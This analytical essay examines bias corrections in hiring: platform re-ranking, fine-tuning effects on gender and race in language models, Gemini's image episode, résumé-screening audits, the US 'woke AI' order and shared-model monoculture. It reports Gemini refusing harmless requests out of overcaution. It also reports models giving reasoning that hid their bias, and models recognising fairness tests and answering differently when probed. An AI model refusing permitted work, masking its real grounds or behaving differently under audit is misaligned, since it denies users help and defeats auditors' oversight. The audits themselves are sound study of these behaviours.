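Whether announcing a correction or hiding it loses more users depends on how likely discovery is and how much worse the reaction would then be. Suppose 10% of the people who lose exposure would leave a platform that announced a correction at the start, and 30% would leave if they discovered a hidden one. Secrecy then loses more users on average once the chance of discovery exceeds one in three. If the chance is 10% a year, the cumulative chance passes one in three in the fourth year. A company that judged the correction by a three-month trial would see only the advantage of secrecy.

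A platform can also publish the rule without marking it on every list, as LinkedIn's engineers did by describing their method in a paper. If the Banerjee experiment is a good guide, this should provoke less anger than telling each person that the correction kept them from getting a job. It also leaves less hidden information to be exposed later. But people who don't know that the rule affected them can't challenge it, which is a drawback for anyone who believes that individuals have a right to equal consideration.

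A platform could go further and tell people how much the rule affected them. A university usually can't say which rejected applicants would have got in without a quota, but a platform can run the ranking with and without the correction. It could tell a man that his average position had gone from 4.1 to 4.4. Most people would learn that they had lost little or nothing, so fewer would blame the correction for every rejection. The few who had lost a lot would learn that too, and might be angrier than before.

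A laboratory experiment could test these predictions. Participants would take a skills test, and a program would rank them for a paid job. The researchers would tell some participants beforehand that the ranking corrects for bias against women, tell others only after they had lost, and tell the rest nothing. They could also vary the stated reason, telling some people that the correction undoes employers' biased clicks and others that it raises the number of women hired. Every participant would then rate new candidates and divide money between them. If secrecy is the problem, those who found out late should treat the women among these candidates worse than those who knew from the start. If people mainly object to the correction itself, these two groups should behave alike, and only those who never heard about it should treat the women better.

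## Models trained to shift outcomes across a whole society

LinkedIn's re-ranking program is separate software that engineers can read, test and switch off, but a general language model can favour a group without containing a separate rule for doing so. Employers use these models to score résumés, suggest salaries and describe candidates. What a model learned about stereotypes in training can affect all of these tasks at every employer that uses it.

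### How a general model comes to correct a distribution

A developer first trains a base model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, and the model learns the associations in that text. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) reports that 82% of the stories generated by GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a male main character.

The simplest way to change such a pattern is to add an instruction to the prompt. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) tested one-sentence instructions on models filling in a pronoun. Without an instruction, the chance of a female pronoun loosely followed women's share of the occupation in US labour statistics. A large model used neutral pronouns or chose between male and female more or less at random when told to avoid gender stereotypes, and it matched the statistics accurately when asked to.

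In fine-tuning, the developer changes the model itself by training it further on examples of good answers, and often on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. If the markers tend to choose stories with female engineers, the model will write about more female engineers, and the tendency may carry over to tasks nobody marked.

Training can also shift outcomes as a side effect. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, whose developer publishes its training data and a copy of the model after each training stage. They asked each copy to write about a worker in one of 15 occupations, using prompts that didn't state the worker's gender. The last column below shows what their results would mean for an occupation in which the base model made 40% of the workers women.

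| Copy of the model | Odds of a female worker, relative to the base model | Share of women, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 40% |
| After training on good answers | 2.31 | 61% |
| After training on better and worse answers | 2.77 | 65% |
| After training on tasks a program can check | 3.14 | 68% |

The set of good answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and for most of the 15 occupations it mentioned men more often than women. Gadhia and her co-authors concluded that these data can't explain so large a shift, and did not identify the cause. One guess is that training against stereotypes may teach a model a general habit of writing about women. The base model already overrepresented women relative to labour statistics in nearly every occupation they checked, so the later training strengthened this existing tilt.

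A model can write about more women and still reproduce stereotypes. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, newer models produced far more female characters than GPT-2, but their ranking of occupations from most male to most female still largely matched people's stereotypes. In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), models exaggerated existing imbalances across 41 occupations, writing too few women into mostly male jobs and too many into mostly female ones. The study found no general surplus of women, and at the median occupation the models fell 6.1 percentage points short of women's real share. We therefore can't infer which way a model's output leans from the fact that a developer fine-tuned it.

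### Google's account of the Gemini images

Developers rarely say what distribution they are aiming for. Google came closest in February 2024, after it stopped its Gemini chatbot from making images of people, a feature it had launched three weeks earlier. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because someone anywhere in the world who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. He said that users who asked for a specific type of person, or for people in a particular historical setting, should have gotten exactly that.

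Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said the tuning made no exception for cases that clearly should not show a range of people, and that the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Users posted pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Gemini also often refused to draw white people. Conservative commentators and others accused Google of bias against white people, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias".

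Google's stated aim makes sense for requests that leave a person's identity open. A football player can be of any ethnicity, but history limits which ethnicities are accurate for a soldier in the German army of 1943. A quota law normally lists the posts and groups it covers. Google's correction had no such list, so it also applied to requests where it made the answer false.

Uncorrected models can also produce inaccurate pictures. Women are 48% of American scientists, but 1% to 18% of the scientists drawn by the four open image models in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026). Across 20 occupations, women's share in these models' pictures averaged 20 to 31 percentage points below their real share.

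Anyone could see that the Gemini pictures were wrong. If a résumé screener had a similar fault, each decision would look ordinary, and only comparing many decisions would reveal the fault.

### What audits of hiring decisions have found

A correspondence audit makes that comparison by giving a model matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest such audit across different models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name, and matched them to about 6,000 real American job adverts. They then asked fourteen models to answer "yes" or "no" on whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

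The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, answered yes for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. That is slightly more than the 1.6-point gap among human recruiters in the field experiment that Gao and his co-authors used as their template. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, though the two smallest gaps could be due to chance given how many models the team tested. The other four showed no clear gap. OpenAI's small models favoured white names in 2023, Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and neither in 2026.

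The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' fine-tuning first overcorrected the old bias and then became more precise. That fits the OpenAI results, but unlike Gadhia's team, they didn't compare models before and after fine-tuning. The contrast with 2023 is based on only one model from one company. Model size may also matter as much as release date, since the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama had the largest pro-Black gap, while a 70-billion-parameter version released four months later had none.

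An average gap also understates how often a name changes the answer. The smaller Llama gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The 3.01-point gap implies that it favored the Black candidate in about 2,180 of those and the white candidate in about 1,460. Many of these differences probably reflect arbitrary effects of particular names, but someone who believes each applicant has a right to equal consideration would still object to them.

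An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 give each of about 361,000 invented résumés a score out of 100, and found that the effects of race and gender interact (*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, 2024). Compared with white men with similar résumés, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The team later tested four more models, and VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five favoured women and most scored Black men below white men. An audit that reported only one average for Black candidates could miss these differences, because the women's gain would offset the men's loss.

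Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models separately whether to hire a candidate and what to pay. Across all the models, women were about 14% more likely to be recommended for hire than men with identical résumés. But most of the models recommended slightly lower pay for women, with a gap of under 3% when the researchers combined industries. The paper was published in April 2026, but it comes from a 2024 thesis and covers models of that time, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2.

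The audit *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, November 2026) also found a gap in salary estimates. The team gave five mostly older models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male version got the higher average salary estimate, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from wording, because the team described the men with words like "decisive" and the women with words like "empathetic". When both versions used the same words, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the expert.

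The newest models look more even-handed, at least in simple tests. In September 2026, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable gap. Individual models could still have small gaps. One of the five, Qwen3.5, had favoured Black names by about one point in the audit by Gao's team. A gap of that size in one model would add only 0.2 points to the five-model average, which is about the largest average gap consistent with the paper's hiring results.

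### Why the audits disagree

Different studies of the same model, GPT-3.5, reached opposite conclusions about gender.

| Question put to GPT-3.5 | Whom it favoured | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Should this candidate get a phone interview? | Men, by 1.92 percentage points | Gao and colleagues |
| How good is this résumé, from 0 to 100? | Women, by 0.45 points | An and colleagues |
| What would you pay this candidate? | Men | Gerszberg and colleagues; Keita and colleagues |

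We can't attribute the whole difference between the hiring and pay results to the question, because the résumés also differed, and perhaps the exact version of the model did too. But the question plausibly explains some of it. "Would you hire her?" resembles the discrimination cases that developers train models to handle carefully, whereas a salary question resembles a request to predict what people earn, and women earn less on average. If that is right, fine-tuning corrected the answers to questions that looked like tests of prejudice and left answers to related questions unchanged.

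Details in a prompt can change how much bias a model shows. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with simple hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and, in some tests, an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black over white candidates and women over men, even though the prompts still told models not to discriminate. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications and didn't reveal the bias.

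Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the models' internal calculations. They averaged a model's internal activity on text about Black people and on text about white people, and called the difference a "race direction". They then shifted the model's internal activity for every application to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, so their results don't show whether adding a company's careers page to the prompt would bring the gap back in today's models.

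The wording of a job advert can also change a model's recommendations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs Applied*, tested six small models that anyone can download. Women got weaker recommendations for jobs whose adverts used words like "competitive" and "decisive", and non-white candidates did worse when an advert included "seamless cultural fit". The gender result is hard to interpret because the adverts with those words were for jobs such as regional director, while the comparison adverts were for jobs such as patient care coordinator. The race result is more convincing because each pair of adverts had the same job title.

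Models can often detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models rank four applications that were identical except for names signalling race, the models ranked every set as a tie. When prompted later for the purpose of the request, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also gave ties every time the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may simply reflect that the applications were otherwise the same. Either way, a company that checks a model by swapping names on one résumé and requesting a ranking will learn nothing. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models stopped giving ties and only 2% of their answers mentioned a test. In those rankings, appearing first in the prompt helped a candidate at least as much as any race did.

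A name-swapping audit and a count of who passes can also give different results. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) used models to score about 10,000 matches between candidates and jobs, based on real applications with the names removed. GPT-4o gave a passing score to 77% of Asian, 69% of white and 66% of Black candidates. These gaps don't prove bias, because the candidates may have differed in experience. The researchers also work for Eightfold, whose own hiring product came out best in the study.

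A model can favour Black applicants in an audit with matched résumés and still pass them at a lower rate than white applicants. Suppose it passes 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants when it can't see names, and seeing names adds two points for Black applicants. The audit would find a two-point bias in their favour, but in the employer's records their pass rate would still be three points below that of white applicants. Someone who believes in equal treatment would want to remove the two-point bias, while someone who wants to integrate the firm would care more about the three-point gap.

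### The US order on "woke" AI

On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). According to Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*, the order's examples include models that altered historical facts, as Gemini's pictures had. The main rule, summarised in AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government*, is that federal agencies should buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

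The government enforces the rule through its contracts. According to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a supplier that breaks the rule and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for shutting the system down. Suppliers must disclose documents such as system prompts (the standing instructions they give a model) and test results, but they don't have to disclose the model's internal parameters. The foundation calls the order's implications for Black communities "deeply concerning".

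These rules seem better suited to catching an instruction than a side effect. An official who read the system prompt would find a sentence telling the model to diversify its pictures, but nothing in OLMo 3's prompt would explain why that model writes about so many women, which its developer may never have intended. An agency could test for group bias directly by swapping names in disguised comparisons, but the order doesn't make clear whether a one-point gap with no known cause would count as an ideological judgment.

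The government was still turning the order into contract terms in late 2026. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, drafted a clause on AI. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported in August that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of it, including its "unbiased AI principles". On 1 October the agency issued a version that incorporated some of the public comments, without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It was due to take effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). By 23 October the Defense Department had given its own buyers guidance on carrying out the order (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

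The order doesn't apply to a private employer's résumé screener. It could still affect one, because a developer that changes a model to keep government customers may sell the changed model to everyone.

### What a quota has that a model lacks

A law can impose a quota on thousands of employers at once, but they know about it and each has to act on it. A software update can change which group a model favours for all the employers who use it. If an employer had used GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4o-mini, then GPT-5.4-mini, and its prompts had the same effect as those in the audit by Gao's team, it would have gone from favouring white names to favouring Black names to favouring neither, without anyone at the firm deciding to make those changes.

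A quota also sets a numerical target. India's central government publishes the shares it reserves, so anyone can check whether it has met or exceeded them, and LinkedIn's program has a target too. The fine-tuned models in these audits had no declared share at which their correction would be complete, so it is hard to say whether a model's correction has gone too far or is no longer needed.

Rejected applicants have less recourse as well. A Brazilian student rejected by a committee can appeal to a second one. A job applicant usually doesn't know that a model scored her, let alone that her name affected the score. She may be able to sue, and in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed a class action against Workday, a maker of hiring software, over alleged discrimination against Black, female and older applicants. But a lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to correct one score. An employer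 could much more cheaply rescore any disputed application under one or more different names and have a person review it if the result changes.

Corrections from different sources can also stack. Suppose women are 30% of the people who could apply for a job, and applicants pass through an outreach tool, a screening model and a recruiter's shortlist. At each stage women get through at 1.2 times the men's rate, which multiplies the ratio of women to men by 1.2:

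ratio of women to men at the end = (30 / 70) × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 0.74

| After | Women's share if each stage favours women | Women's share if each stage favours men equally strongly |
|---|---|---|
| No stages | 30% | 30% |
| Outreach tool | 34% | 26% |
| Screening model | 38% | 23% |
| Recruiter's shortlist | 42.5% | 20% |

Each manager who looks at one stage sees a change of about four points, and only someone who compares the first pool with the final shortlist sees the full 12.5-point change. The recruiter may not know that the screening model already favours women, and the model's developer can't know what each employer's recruiters do.

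A rule with a target doesn't stack in this way. If the screening model guaranteed women at least 30% of the places and the recruiter applied the same rule, the recruiter's rule would change nothing as long as women still had 30% or more. The danger of stacking comes from boosts with no stopping point, and an undeclared correction is effectively one of them.

The audits don't measure stacking, and most of the gaps they report are smaller than in this example. Black women's advantage in An's study amounts to a pass rate about 1.05 times white men's, and three stages like that would raise women's share from 30% to only 33%. Three stages with the 14% hiring advantage that Gerszberg and her co-authors measured would raise it to 39%. A boost may also cancel a bias elsewhere. If the recruiter favours men by a factor of 1.2, a screening model that favours women by the same factor brings their share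 back to 30%, and removing that boost would make the outcome less equal.

### When many employers share an uncorrected bias

The table's last column shows the opposite danger, in which the same bias against women acts at several stages and nobody corrects it. Some models do have this bias. University of Washington researchers tested three models that rank résumés and reported that they favoured white names 85% of the time and women's names only 11% of the time. The models never ranked a Black man's name above a white man's. People who see a biased recommendation often follow it, so a human reviewer may not remove the bias.

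The best evidence on shared software comes from Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained pymetrics' records of about four million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The company had applicants play online games and recommended some of them to employers. Its programs were not language models, and they were not given names or résumés.

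US regulators generally look more closely when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each program. Over all applications, it recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 90%, which is above the 80% threshold. But the rule applies to each job separately, and Bommasani and colleagues found a ratio below 80% for Black applicants in about one job in ten, even after allowing for the number of jobs they tested. Those jobs received 26% of all applications from Black candidates.

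Combining jobs can hide such a gap. Suppose two jobs each attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants. For the first job, 60 from each group are selected. For the second, 40 Black and 60 white applicants are selected, so the ratio of Black to white selection rates is 67%. Across both jobs, 100 Black and 120 white applicants are selected, and the ratio is 83%.

The same people also tended to be rejected everywhere. Of those who applied to ten jobs, 4% got no recommendation, more than chance would produce. One reason is that pymetrics stored most of an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against someone at many firms. When the researchers ran every applicant through every program, each got at least one recommendation, though some of the 4% may have been weak candidates. In a simulation of people who applied widely, it took 25 applications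 to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. In the field experiment on human recruiters that Gao's team used as its template, rejections by different firms did look independent.

Language models could have a stronger effect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interview a quarter of the applicants for similar jobs. If ten firms chose independently, only about 6% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the tenth power). If all ten used one model with the same job description, they would interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%.

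*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that getting an interview is not the same as getting a job. If ten firms have one vacancy each and forty people apply, ten people get jobs and thirty don't, whether or not the firms share a model. If they do, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on down the shared list. Sharing a model therefore changes which people are left out but not how many. The paper accepts that one shared model is more likely to be biased against a group than many separate models are to all be biased against it, but notes that separate models can shut a group out in other ways.

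This is a good answer to the claim that shared models destroy jobs. But the thirty people at the bottom of the list will probably be there again when the next ten vacancies open, whereas with separate models some of them would move up. If the shared model also ranks a group too low, that group will be overrepresented among the people left out each time.

One shared model is at least easier to repair, since its developer can fix a bias for every employer at once, but the same update could also spread a new mistake to all of them. Using different models limits the spread of both biases and new mistakes, and which models employers choose seems to matter less than whether they use different ones. In the simulation, exclusion was only somewhat higher when employers picked different models from one company than when they picked at random, and in both cases it was far lower than when they all used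 the same model.
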